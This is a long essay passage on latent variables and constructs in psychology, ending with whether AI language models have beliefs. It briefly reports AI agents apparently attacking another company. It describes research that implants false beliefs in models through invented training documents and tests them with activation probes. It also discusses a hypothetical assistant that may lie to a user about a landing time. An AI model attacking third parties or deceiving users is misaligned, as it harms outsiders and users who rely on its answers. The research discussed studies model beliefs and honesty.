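Behaviourists wanted psychology to be a science of observable behaviour, and intervening variables suited them because they carried little risk of error. B. F. Skinner assumed nothing about what happens inside an animal, so no discovery there could prove him wrong. Clark Hull, who devised elaborate equations for learning, wrote that a variable was safe to use once it was anchored to observable things on both sides. MacCorquodale and Meehl thought this too strict as a requirement, since much of modern physics would fail it. Hull himself didn't meet it in some of his best explanations, which relied on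 events inside the animal that didn't follow from his data.

MacCorquodale and Meehl thought that a hypothetical construct should be not just convenient but true, or at least compatible with the findings of neighbouring sciences. Their example of a construct that fails this standard is libido. Psychoanalysts introduced the word as a harmless name for a person's sexual needs, then began to explain things by saying that libido flows, gets dammed up and returns to earlier channels, although the nervous system has no pipes through which it could flow. MacCorquodale and Meehl objected that psychoanalysts had started to treat a summary term as the name of a substance without saying so. They did not object to libido's being unobservable.

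Beliefs could be constructs of either sort. On Schwitzgebel's account, the host's belief is rather like a wire's resistance, though he counts feelings among the dispositions. On Fodor's, it is a sentence in the brain, which is more like an electron. Posłajko thinks that ordinary people slide from one sort to the other, as the psychoanalysts did. Skinner suspected that grammar encourages this. *Latent variables* (Borsboom, 2009), a chapter on psychological measurement, quotes Skinner's warning that anyone who has formed the noun "ability" from the adjective "able" is in trouble.

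### Four tests and one cause

When psychologists give a group of people several tests of mental ability, those who do well on one nearly always tend to do well on the others. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that a single unobserved attribute, general intelligence or *g*, affects all the scores. Psychologists call such an attribute a latent variable, and they use similar models for personality traits such as extraversion.

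In the simplest model, a person's score on test *i* is

X*ᵢ* = λ*ᵢ*F + e*ᵢ*

where F is the latent variable, λ*ᵢ* is the test's loading (its correlation with F), and e*ᵢ* is everything that affects only that test, including luck. All the scores are on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Since the tests have nothing in common except F, people with exactly the same F should show no correlation between one test and another. In the whole group, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. If four tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the first two correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the full set is:

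| | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Test 2 | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Test 3 | | | 0.30 |

Nobody can observe F, but anyone can check what the model implies about these correlations. If r₁₂ is the correlation between tests 1 and 2, and so on, then r₁₂ × r₃₄ = 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168, and r₁₃ × r₂₄ = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168. Under the model, the two results must be equal because both are the product of the same four loadings. If tests 3 and 4 were both vocabulary tests, they would share something besides F, and their correlation might be 0.50 instead of 0.30. Then r₁₂ × r₃₄ would be 0.28, and the psychologist would have to give up the idea that F alone connects the four tests.

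So the model can fail the test, but passing it is weaker evidence for a latent variable than it may seem. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, mention a demonstration in which people tossed coins and a researcher treated the tosses as answers to test questions. The results fit a standard latent-variable model perfectly, though the tosses presumably didn't reflect any ability. A good fit also doesn't show what a latent variable is like. Psychologists explain certain correlations by five dimensions of personality, but six distinct types of people would explain them just as well.

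### What users of the model assume

Borsboom and colleagues argue that psychologists who use latent-variable models are committed to realism. If the latent variable were only a weighted total of the scores, as a behaviourist might say, each set of questions would define its own variable. Psychologists could then make no sense of a computerised test that gives harder questions to more able people and places everyone on one scale.

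In choosing a measurement model, a researcher also makes an assumption about what causes what. To measure dominance, psychologists ask people whether they try to control others or would make a good military leader, and assume that people say yes because they are dominant. Sociologists measure socioeconomic status by income, education and neighbourhood, but they assume that a pay rise raises a person's status rather than the reverse. Such an index can help predict people's health even if status is nothing more than its components. By modelling dominance as a cause of people's answers, psychologists treat it as something that exists before anyone answers a question.

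Borsboom and colleagues also argue from the possibility of error. If John scores higher than his sister Jane on an intelligence test, psychologists allow that Jane may still be more intelligent, and they can estimate how likely that is. But they could hardly be wrong about who is more intelligent if there were no fact about it.

These arguments show what psychologists assume, but not that the assumptions are true. An astronomer who estimated the size of a crystalline sphere also assumed that the sphere existed, and it didn't. Psychologists could be wrong about a construct even if it caused nothing, just as an engineer can be wrong about a van's centre of gravity, which doesn't push or pull on anything. The claim that dominance produces the answers needs separate evidence, and psychologists still disagree about whether they have such evidence for constructs in general. Replication Index's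 *Attack on the Pseudometricians* (2024), which defends latent variables, complains that a prize-winning personality psychologist had recently compared them to the Easter bunny.

### Einstein and the next number

The usual evidence for general intelligence comes from testing many people once each. Borsboom and colleagues think this evidence can support the claim that Einstein would outscore John because he is more intelligent than John. They deny that it shows intelligence operating within Einstein, so it would not support the claim, natural as it seems, that he could not have come up with E = mc² without his extraordinary intelligence.

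They imagine him taking a test that asks for the next number in the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, keeps them in working memory, recalls how to add, tries a few rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. This explains his answer by perception, memory and insight, but not by intelligence, because psychologists introduced that concept to explain how people differ, not how any one of them arrives at an answer.

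Comparisons between people can mislead us about what happens within one person. Practised typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners, but any one typist will probably make more mistakes if she speeds up. Being taller, by contrast, has the same effect in both kinds of comparison, since a man in platform shoes can reach the same shelf as a taller man. Nobody has shown that intelligence works like height. In simulations by Peter Molenaar and colleagues, some of the simulated people had one latent variable and others had two or more, yet a model with only one or two latent variables fitted the group's scores very well. A model can therefore fit a population without being true of most of the people in it.

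Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replies to Weinberger's claim that a latent variable, such as intelligence, can be a cause only if it is a cause within each person. That claim seems right on Woodward's account of causation, which requires an intervention on a person's intelligence. Swapping Einstein for John doesn't count as one, because it changes the whole person. If this is correct, statistics on individual differences support a causal claim only when we add an untested assumption about individuals.

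Realists about belief can't get much support from these models in any case. When we explain the host's departure by his belief, we compare him with himself, not with other people. A trait model could predict everyone's scores perfectly without supporting such a comparison. Experiments that change people's intentions are more relevant, despite their faults.

### Lakes without a common cause

van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, asked whether mental tests could correlate without anything like *g*. They compare a mind to a lake. An ecologist who surveys several lakes might find that those with better water also have more kinds of fish and plants, and she could calculate a general factor of lake quality from her measurements. She wouldn't have to conclude that good lakes contain more of some one ingredient. Plants can keep water clear, and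 clear water lets plants grow, so a lake that does well in one respect will tend to do well in others.

Mental abilities may help one another in the same way. A child with a better short-term memory finds it easier to learn strategies for solving problems, and good strategies make better use of her memory. In the mutualism model, each ability grows according to this equation:

dx*ᵢ*/dt = a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ*(1 − x*ᵢ*/K*ᵢ*) + a*ᵢ* Σ M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ*/K*ᵢ*

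Here x*ᵢ* is a person's level of ability *i*, a*ᵢ* is how quickly it grows, K*ᵢ* is the level it would reach without help, and M*ᵢⱼ* is how much ability *j* helps it. The sum covers all the other abilities.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities each, and set every M*ᵢⱼ* to 0.05. They drew each person's sixteen limits independently, so that a high limit for memory said nothing about the limit for vocabulary. An ability stops growing when it equals its own limit plus 0.05 times the sum of the other fifteen abilities. Solving the sixteen equations together gives

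x*ᵢ* = (K*ᵢ* + 0.2S) ÷ 1.05

where S is the sum of all the person's limits. Every ability therefore depends partly on its own limit and partly on the same total. That is enough to produce a correlation of about 0.51 between any two of them. With only two abilities, the same amount of help would produce a correlation of about 0.10. Small benefits add up when many abilities exchange them.

The correlations in the simulation were close to 0.5, and a model with one latent variable fitted them well. When the researchers set the help to zero, the correlations almost disappeared. They returned when the researchers kept the help at zero but made the limits correlate, as the limits would if something like *g* affected all of them.

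S is only a sum, though a defender of *g* could say that it is *g* under another name, since it affects every ability. One person may have a high total because of her memory, another because of his gift for languages, and a third because she has no weak points. A neuroscientist who looked for a common cause of their high totals wouldn't find one. In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms, S is an intervening variable, while Spearman's mental energy was a hypothetical construct.

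In this simple version, mutualism implies exactly the same correlations as a single common cause with equal loadings. More data of the same kind would never distinguish them, so the success of Spearman's model is no evidence for *g* over mutualism. Other kinds of evidence might distinguish them. In 1949 Nancy Bayley found essentially no correlation between children's test scores in their first three years and their scores at eighteen. Mutualism predicts this, because an ability's final level doesn't depend on its starting level, though a believer in *g* can answer that tests for infants measure something else. If someone could raise the limit on one ability, then under mutualism, with the numbers above, every other ability would rise by about a sixth as much, whereas the others would not change if only *g* connected the tests.

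Mutualism gives no reason to doubt that memory or vocabulary exists. It replaces *g* with sixteen other constructs, which it assumes are real. A selective realist, who accepts only the parts of a theory that produce its success, would have to ask of each one whether the data could be explained without it, as mutualism explains them without *g*.

### One name, several things

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) held that researchers need to investigate what a test measures whenever no accepted criterion fully defines the quality being tested. Hardly any construct has such a criterion. One method is to measure the construct in different ways and check whether the results agree, as the amount of silver an electric current deposits agrees with how far the current deflects a needle.

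In *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019) studied self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour for the sake of long-term goals. They had 522 people complete 37 tasks and 22 questionnaires online. One task required people to respond quickly but hold back when a stop signal appeared. The questionnaires covered traits such as impulsiveness and risk-taking. Results on the tasks and questionnaires were only very weakly related, and neither could be used to predict the other. Many psychologists would have expected someone who finds it hard to stop in the task to describe herself as impulsive.

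The researchers also tried to predict what people reported about their lives, including their drinking, smoking, finances and mental health. They tested each prediction on people whose data they hadn't used to make it. On average, the questionnaires accounted for 10% of the variance in these outcomes and the tasks for 1%. The most they accounted for in any outcome was 29% for the questionnaires and 6% for the tasks. Noisy measurement can't fully explain the tasks' weak predictions, because the combined task scores were stable when 150 of the participants repeated all the tasks and questionnaires. Eisenberg and colleagues concluded that self-regulation is not a coherent construct.

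The questionnaires' better results are hard to interpret. People reported on both their personalities and their lives, so any tendency to flatter themselves would affect both. Someone may also call herself impulsive because she knows that she drinks a lot. Her score would then summarise her drinking rather than explain it, and impulsiveness would again be an intervening variable.

The tasks may be better evidence for mental processes than these figures suggest. An experiment can show that everyone needs time to cancel a movement and still be useless for ranking people, if they all need about the same time. Eisenberg and colleagues don't deny that people have systems for particular jobs, such as detecting conflict or weighing a small reward now against a larger one later. Scores on tasks about delayed rewards correlated with one another and were largely separate from the rest. The study counts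 against the assumption, encouraged by the name "self-regulation", that a single faculty lies behind all these abilities.

Elizabeth Beam and colleagues (2021) asked a similar question about the brain. Textbooks and funding bodies divide the mind into categories such as cognition, emotion and social processes, and researchers often look for the brain circuits that belong to each. According to Stanford HAI, a research institute at Beam's university, her team used software to analyse more than 18,000 papers that reported brain scans. Instead of starting from the usual categories, they grouped brain structures and mental terms by how they occurred together in the papers. When they checked the groups against papers they had set aside, the links between structures and terms held up better for the new groups than for the leading frameworks in neuroscience and psychiatry. An early version had six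 groups, several of which had no counterpart in the standard neuroscience framework.

A later test used the scans instead of the words. In *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework*, Quah, Jo and colleagues analysed 84 maps of brain activity from 19 studies with 6,192 participants. Many psychiatrists use this framework to organise research. Again, categories drawn from the data fitted better than the official ones. But the new categories come from a latent-variable model and, as with intelligence, a good fit doesn't prove that a single mechanism underlies each one.

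Neither result is much of a problem for functionalists, who hold that a good mental category need not match any single circuit. Memory differs here from libido, which would require a hydraulic mechanism that the brain lacks. The results do weaken the common argument that a mental category must be real because part of the brain becomes active when people use it. Activity in a region is poor evidence for the category "emotion" if the same activity would fit a different category better. These studies also give some support to Griffiths's doubts about emotion as a scientific category, which he based on the variety of mechanisms involved.

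### Findings that don't come back

All of this assumes that psychologists have successes to explain. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported its attempts to repeat 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. The original studies had found a statistically significant effect in 97% of cases, but the replications did in only 36%, and the effects in the replications were on average about half as large. About half of the findings in cognitive psychology held up, compared with a quarter in social psychology. SCORE, a larger project across the social and behavioural sciences, reported in 2026 on findings from 164 papers. About half of the papers held up, and the typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

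Some failures won't count against the construct, because they result from a change in the participants or from bad luck. But Fodor's argument needs the whole record, and a journal that prints mostly positive results leaves failures out. The strength of the evidence also depends on how easily a prediction could have failed. Meehl (1990) distinguishes strong theories, which predict a number, from weak ones, which predict only that one group will score higher than another. A weak theory could get the direction right half the time by luck. If its prediction has a 0.9 chance of success when the construct is real and a 0.5 chance when it is not, one success multiplies the odds that the construct is real by 1.8, compared with nine for the theories in the earlier calculation.

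Inferring a new psychological construct is most vulnerable to error when the inference rests on a single surprising effect. In 1998 Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported that people who had resisted a plate of fresh biscuits gave up sooner on an impossible puzzle. To explain this, they proposed a hypothetical construct, a limited reserve of self-control that runs down with use. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested the idea on more than 2,000 people, using a different pair of tasks, and found an effect close to zero. If using self-control on one task doesn't make the next one harder, there is no effect for the reserve to explain.

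Replication failures cast much less doubt on constructs that rest on many findings. In 2019 Christopher Soto repeated tests of 78 published links between personality traits and life outcomes, and 87% of them held up, though they were usually somewhat weaker. The positive correlations among mental tests are about as reliable as anything in psychology, but they don't settle the dispute about *g*, because a finding can be perfectly repeatable without showing what causes it. Replication failures are also not evidence about how often people do the everyday things they say they will, such as turning up at an airport.

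Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's case that belief is a natural kind relies on surprising generalisations about belief. Their best example was that people paid a dollar to lie changed their minds, which psychologists usually attribute to discomfort. In 2024, 39 laboratories published a test of the same theory with nearly 4,900 students. Some of the students wrote essays in favour of something they opposed. The theory implies that those who felt free to refuse should change their minds more than those who had been told to write, but they didn't. Students who wrote against their own view did shift towards the position they argued for, and did so more than students who wrote about something neutral, but discomfort needn't be the reason. They had just spent several minutes thinking of arguments for that position and may have found some convincing.

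## Beliefs and intentions in AI systems

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated how a large group of AI agents came to attack another company. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), explains the attack partly by the agents' apparent motives and a false belief they held. An explanation like this is literally true only if the agents wanted and believed things. If it is just a convenient way of talking, their behaviour needs another explanation.

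An agent of this kind is a language model connected to tools, so that some of the text it produces runs a program or sends an email. A language model is a network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Training adjusts the network's numbers, called weights, until the network predicts existing text well. Further training favours responses that people or other models rate highly. This description doesn't mention beliefs, but neither would a cell-by-cell description of the host's brain.

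### A new name for Robespierre

Some people who doubt that language models have beliefs compare the models to libraries. The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls them a cultural technology, which passes on what people have written, as a printing press does. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use the name "bibliotechnism" for the view that models are such a technology and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. A photocopy of a biography can refer to Shakespeare although the copier knows nothing about him, because the person who wrote the original did. On this view, a model's output gets its meaning from earlier writers in much the same way.

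Models also write sentences that nobody has written before, but Lederman and Mahowald think that bibliotechnists can explain most of these. A program that replaces the name in any sentence with another name from its stock might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. The words come from earlier writers, and the program preserves the sentence's structure. Likewise, a language model produces intelligible text because people trained it on intelligible text rather than gibberish.

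New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was later executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though presumably no earlier writer had used it for him. A model could also draw a picture out of typed characters, name its parts and use those names to describe it. No earlier writer could have referred to those parts, because they didn't exist until the model drew them.

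According to a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for something. If a language model has such intentions, there is no puzzle about how it can introduce a name. If it doesn't, the intention presumably has to come from a person, and Lederman and Mahowald find a difficulty with each candidate. It might come from the model's builders, but it would be odd if a model built to chat could produce a meaningful name and the same model built only to measure how probable sentences are could not. It might come from the person who typed the request, but a program that generates random text could produce the same request by chance, with no intention behind it. The reader's intention doesn't seem to be enough either. A reader could learn about the weather from a frog that croaked something like "rain" on nights before rain, but the frog wouldn't be using an English word.

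Lederman and Mahowald claim only that such cases are some evidence that models have attitudes, and they have some sympathy with the reply that "Marion Starlight" doesn't refer to anyone. That reply is quite attractive, because a reader's ability to work out that the description fits Robespierre doesn't show that the name refers to him. Footprints don't refer to anyone, even though a detective can use them to work out who was in the garden.

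Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald take an explanation to be good if its predictions are accurate enough, cover many different circumstances and are easy to work out. Suppose someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history. If we suppose that the model believes this, we can predict that it will say Lu reads French and holds office hours, which nobody could easily work out from the model's weights. Attributing beliefs can also help us predict what a model will say after it makes something up. If it claims without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can expect it to say that Lu's office is in Cambridge. But if its answers to follow-up questions were wildly inconsistent on every topic, attributing beliefs to it would predict very little, and interpretationists would conclude that it had none.

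### Maps of a board and moves in a game

Someone who follows Fodor will also want to know what is inside the model. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models have internal representations of the world, but they leave open whether the models have stable dispositions to act.

Their main example of representation is Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as F5 D6 C3. The training data didn't describe the rules or the board. The researchers then trained a probe, a separate program that predicts something from a model's activations (the numbers passing through the network as it works). The probe predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

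That isn't enough to show that the model represents the board. The activations might record only the moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the position from them. Researchers can test this by changing the activations that the probe relies on and checking whether the model's next move suits the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein think such results show that models use their representations. Researchers also trained Othello-GPT without any of the games that follow one of the four opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, and it played equally well in those games.

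Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the conditions set by all the main theories of representation. On theories like Dretske's, what a state represents depends on a history of learning or selection. Goldstein and Levinstein point to training as that history, since it keeps the weights that reduce errors.

Critics object that this training rewards a model only for predicting words, not for representing the world accurately. But training can produce beliefs without rewarding them directly. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) quotes Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's suggestion that accurate beliefs may help a model predict tokens, just as they help a person get from Prague to Toronto. The paper argues that many AI systems are agents with beliefs and desires, but it defines both very broadly. A belief is a representation of how things are, and a desire can be just a representation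 of a target state, so a thermostat comes close to having both.

The question about action is harder. Goldstein and Levinstein give little weight to the objection that a model can only write text, since people also do a lot by writing, and the objection has weakened as AI agents have become common. They are more concerned that a slight change in the wording of a request can change what a model does, which makes it hard to say that the model is pursuing any particular goal.

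Mei and colleagues had versions of ChatGPT play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. The older version offered more if it had previously played the responder, while GPT-4's offer stayed the same. But GPT-4 asked for less as responder if it had previously been the proposer. Changes like these don't rule out preferences, since a person might also become more generous after trying the other role. Offers that changed with trivial differences in the instructions would be stronger evidence against preferences. A good test would be to ask a model what it considers a fair offer, have it play under many different wordings, and see whether its stated view predicts its offers better than the wording does.

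Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to the problem of instability. Each session with a model may be a separate agent, so that one wants to write a poem and another wants to win at chess. Or a model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes pursue it by saying things it doesn't believe. The second reply is too vague to test as it stands, because almost any answer could be an attempt to please somebody.

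### Belief without feeling

Schwitzgebel's superficialism holds that belief depends on dispositions and not on how a mind is built, so superficialists give no special weight to the fact that models predict tokens. Suppose an assistant has read the traveller's email to the host. It says "three" when he asks when her plane lands, advises him to leave by two, and corrects him if he writes "four" in his diary. It has many of the dispositions we associate with believing that the plane lands at three. The assistant is much like Jordan, whose mind was built differently from Trina's, and anyone who relies on it will want a word for what it shares with a well-informed friend.

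But the assistant may not become uneasy if the host is still at home at half past two. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls a dispositional account "wide" if it counts dispositions to have conscious experiences and "narrow" if it doesn't. Robert Stalnaker's account is narrow. On his view, something believes that P if it tends to act in ways that would satisfy its desires if P and its other beliefs were true. An agent could do this without feeling anything. According to *AI Wellbeing*, almost all the theories it considers suggest that agents built on language models can have beliefs and desires.

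Schwitzgebel's account of belief includes dispositions to have certain feelings as well as dispositions to behave in certain ways. If an AI assistant has no feelings, it lacks some of the dispositions that go with a belief, and he could say that it is somewhere between believing and not believing. It would be closer to believing that a plane lands at three than to believing that plaid dungarees are hideous, because revulsion is a large part of finding something hideous.

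An assistant could therefore have beliefs on several accounts without being conscious, and its reports of experience are poor evidence that it is conscious. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that models learn from text in which people describe their experiences. This plausibly explains why models produce similar descriptions, whether or not they experience anything. The explanation does less to weaken the claim that the assistant believes the plane lands at three, because that claim also helps us predict what advice the assistant will give.

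Moral status is also a separate question, since someone can accept that an assistant has a belief about a plane without deciding whether anyone could wrong it. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the view that we can harm something by frustrating its desires, in which case it would matter whether models have any. They add that more may be required, such as consciousness.

### Playing a part

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in 2023 that we should think of the language model behind a chat assistant as playing a character. The model is trained on text from many kinds of people, so it can continue a conversation as a doctor or a pirate, and the helpful assistant is another part it can play. On their view, when the assistant says "I believe", we should no more attribute the belief to the model than we attribute Macbeth's ambitions to the actor who plays him.

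They give the example of twenty questions. A person who says she has thought of an object normally has one in mind. A model can say the same, answer all the questions and finally say that the object was a teapot. But if the user regenerates the last reply, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, so it seems never to have settled on one.

The example shows that a model can claim to have something in mind when it doesn't, but not that all such claims are false. An assistant that has read the traveller's email will probably say "three" however many times the host makes it answer again.

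Grzankowski and colleagues examine two general ways of arguing that models have no mental states. Critics may point to a model's failures, or they may explain its successes by how it was trained or how it works. Both arguments give some support to Shanahan's view, since models are sensitive to wording and their training explains why they can play so many parts.

Some failures tell us little about a model's ability to reason. Models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word in pieces such as "str", "aw" and "berry", which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Models have also failed on altered versions of an old riddle about a surgeon who says "I can't operate – that boy is my son!". They gave the usual answer, that the surgeon is the boy's mother, even when the riddle said that his mother had just died. People make a similar mistake,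 and nobody concludes that they can't reason. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they readily answer "two", although it was Noah who had the ark.

How much a failure matters also depends on what we require of a belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's requirements include the discomfort people feel when evidence goes against their beliefs. A model might have no beliefs on an account this specific, even if it answered every question correctly.

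Critics who say that a model is "just predicting the next token" have to show that this explanation of its behaviour competes with one based on beliefs, and that it is better. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt both. We can explain a person's actions by their neurons without denying that they have beliefs. And because everything a model says consists of predicted tokens, the critics' explanation fits anything it might say and doesn't help us predict what it will say. If we suppose instead that the model believes a plane lands at three, we can expect it to object to a taxi booked for four.

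Grzankowski and colleagues defend "modest inflationism", the view that we can sometimes attribute undemanding states such as beliefs and desires to models but should be much more cautious about consciousness. They give some weight to people's readiness to talk about models in this way, though they accept that other evidence could outweigh it. The appeal to how people talk is a weak part of their case, because people once attributed moods to the sea. They are more persuasive when they argue that a state meeting Fodor's conditions would be a genuine mental state, even if human beliefs involve more.

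Shanahan could agree that something in the system keeps track of the landing time and still say that only a character believes anything. But a model has to improvise, unlike an actor who can play a doctor without knowing any medicine because somebody else wrote the lines. To play a travel clerk who answers new questions correctly, the model needs to have information about planes and use it properly, just as a person needs to be good at chess to improvise the part of a chess master convincingly. The role-play view therefore gives us more reason to doubt what a model says about its feelings and wishes than to doubt that it has beliefs about the subjects it handles well.

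### Implanting false beliefs

Researchers have tried to give models false beliefs and then measure how deeply the models hold them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and implanted 24 false claims, one at a time. Some were plausible claims about recent events, and others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The researchers compared three methods: stating the claim in the model's instructions, editing particular weights, and training the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

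One of the claims was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers tested whether a model would use this claim by asking it to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They tested whether the model would give the claim up by telling it that it had just been trained on something false, or by having another model argue with it over four turns.

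Models given a claim only in their instructions often used it but tended to abandon it under pressure. Editing a model's weights to implant a claim worked poorly throughout. Models trained on the documents used most of the claims in new tasks and defended them in argument, and getting them to reason for longer made almost no difference. Models held the absurd claims less firmly. A model trained to believe a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when the researchers asked it to criticize a passage that stated it.

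Slocum and colleagues also examined activations using ordinary truth probes, which classed most of the claims implanted by documents as true. Using a smaller model, they then trained a stricter probe specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. It identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues caution that the model doesn't necessarily disbelieve a claim that the probe can distinguish. The probe may have been detecting a quirk of the invented documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages.

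This method requires new training for every set of claims. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make a single model believe any claim placed in a labelled slot in its instructions. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false claims, each placed after the claim it assumed. They then tested the model on claims it had never seen. A response counted as showing belief only if it relied on the claim without mentioning the instructions. On simple questions, 9% of the original model's responses met this standard, compared with 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000.

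Sutradhar and Roger excluded responses that mentioned the instructions because they wanted the model to believe the claims rather than role-play believing them. But a host who says "her email says three" can believe it just as firmly as one who says "three". When the original model went along with a false claim, its response almost always named the source, so part of the rise from 9% may be a change in how models talk about their sources. They also tried rewarding the model for relying on the claim without naming its source. This raised the scores on some other tests, but they warn that training a model to score well on a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust.

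They therefore also looked for evidence inside the network. They translated activations from its middle layers into words and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false claim, but not when the trained model did. This is some evidence against role play, because we might expect a model that privately rejected a claim to show signs of it. The trained model still gave way under repeated challenge more often than models trained on documents about a single claim.

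### Reading a model's mind

Probes for truth have had mixed results. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann found that it failed on negated statements, so it had learned something other than truth. In 2024 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported better results with larger models, finding a direction in the activations that separated true from false statements across topics. Later work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues suggested that there are two such directions, and only one works the same way for affirmative and negative statements.

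Chalmers proposes a more ambitious programme called propositional interpretability, which would explain AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions. Ideally, researchers would have a running log of everything relevant that a system believes and wants. The log for the host's assistant might record that the assistant is nearly certain the plane lands at three and wants him to arrive on time.

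Friedman and Duede (2026) object in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers can't identify beliefs by studying a network's insides without also studying its behaviour in many situations. A probe that seems to detect truth may instead detect whether a statement is widely believed or sounds reasonable, since true statements usually have those features too. Researchers using a probe may also confuse believing something with accepting it, a distinction Friedman and Duede take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent when she plans his defence, whatever she believes. Acceptance and belief both guide our actions, but acceptance depends on our situation and what is at stake, while belief should follow the evidence. To tell which state a model is in, researchers would have to vary the stakes and the evidence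 separately and watch what it does.

Friedman and Duede raise a similar problem about intentions. The philosopher Williams examined findings about a model writing a rhyming couplet. The model represented a possible last word, such as "hat", well before the end of the line, which looks like planning. But it often wrote a line that would also have suited "cat", and the rejected word still affected what it wrote. Williams concluded that if these states are intentions, they differ from ours, because intending to do something involves a commitment that rules out alternatives. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a second plan open. For example, a host who intends to drive to the airport may take the road past the station in case his car breaks down.

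They compare current work on models to neuroscientists' research on weakly electric fish. The neuroscientists had studied how the fish responded to electrical signals that covered the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals mostly came from other fish trying to communicate, and that prey produced much narrower ones. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

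This is a good objection to relying on probes alone. It is weaker against experiments in which researchers change a model's activations and see what it does next, because those experiments already include behaviour. Behaviour alone would not satisfy everyone either, since Block's machine answers sensibly by looking up every reply on a list. Researchers can examine a language model much more thoroughly than a brain, and it would be strange not to use that advantage.

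### A taxi for four o'clock

Suppose a company's travel assistant has access to two emails, one saying that the plane lands at three and a later one moving the landing to four. When the host asks in a chat window, the assistant says "three". The same model also runs as an agent that can order taxis, and it orders one to meet the plane at four. It does both reliably, however people word their requests. The accounts of belief give different verdicts:

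- On Fodor's account, the answer depends on what is inside the model. If one state meaning that the plane lands at four produces both the order and a deliberately false answer, the model believes "four" and is lying. If two separate states produce the order and the answer, it may have contradictory beliefs.
- On Dennett's account, the model believes whatever the most predictive interpretation says it does. If it gives every customer an early time, we might predict its behaviour best by supposing that it believes "four" and wants people to be punctual. If no single set of beliefs predicts both the chats and the orders, there may be no fact about which time it believes.
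- Schwitzgebel would say that it is in between believing and not believing that the plane lands at three. Posłajko could agree, but would deny that a belief caused the order.
- Curry, who thinks beliefs depend partly on the attributor's model of a believer, could say that the host and the taxi company are both right, if the host's model emphasises what an assistant says and the company's emphasises what it does.
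- On Shanahan's view, the model is playing two parts, a clerk who thinks the plane lands at three and a dispatcher who thinks it lands at four. Neither belief is the model's.
- Friedman and Duede would want more evidence. If the agent changed its order when a wasted taxi became very expensive, but not when a clearer email arrived, it would be accepting "four" rather than believing it.
- Eliminativists and fictionalists would deny that the assistant literally believes either time, but they would say the same about the host.

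The model that used a false law of gravity in its calculations but rejected it in criticism is a similar real case. The host may need to know only that he shouldn't trust the chat window. An engineer who has to fix the assistant needs to know what produced each response, because a lie and a failure to read the later email need different fixes.

### Who or what has the belief

The model contradicts itself about the plane only if the same believer gave the answer and placed the order. The believer could be the model (the network with its fixed weights), a single session in which the network works on a particular text, or the character the model is playing.

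The weights are the same in every session, so they are a natural place to look for general knowledge, such as that Paris is in France. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, they changed its weights, and the false temperature appeared across many tasks. The information about the traveller's plane is in the emails, not the weights, so it affects only sessions that include them. Similarly, the claims that Sutradhar and Roger put in a model's instructions were confined to sessions with those instructions. It may therefore be best to attribute general knowledge to the model and beliefs about the host's plans to the session.

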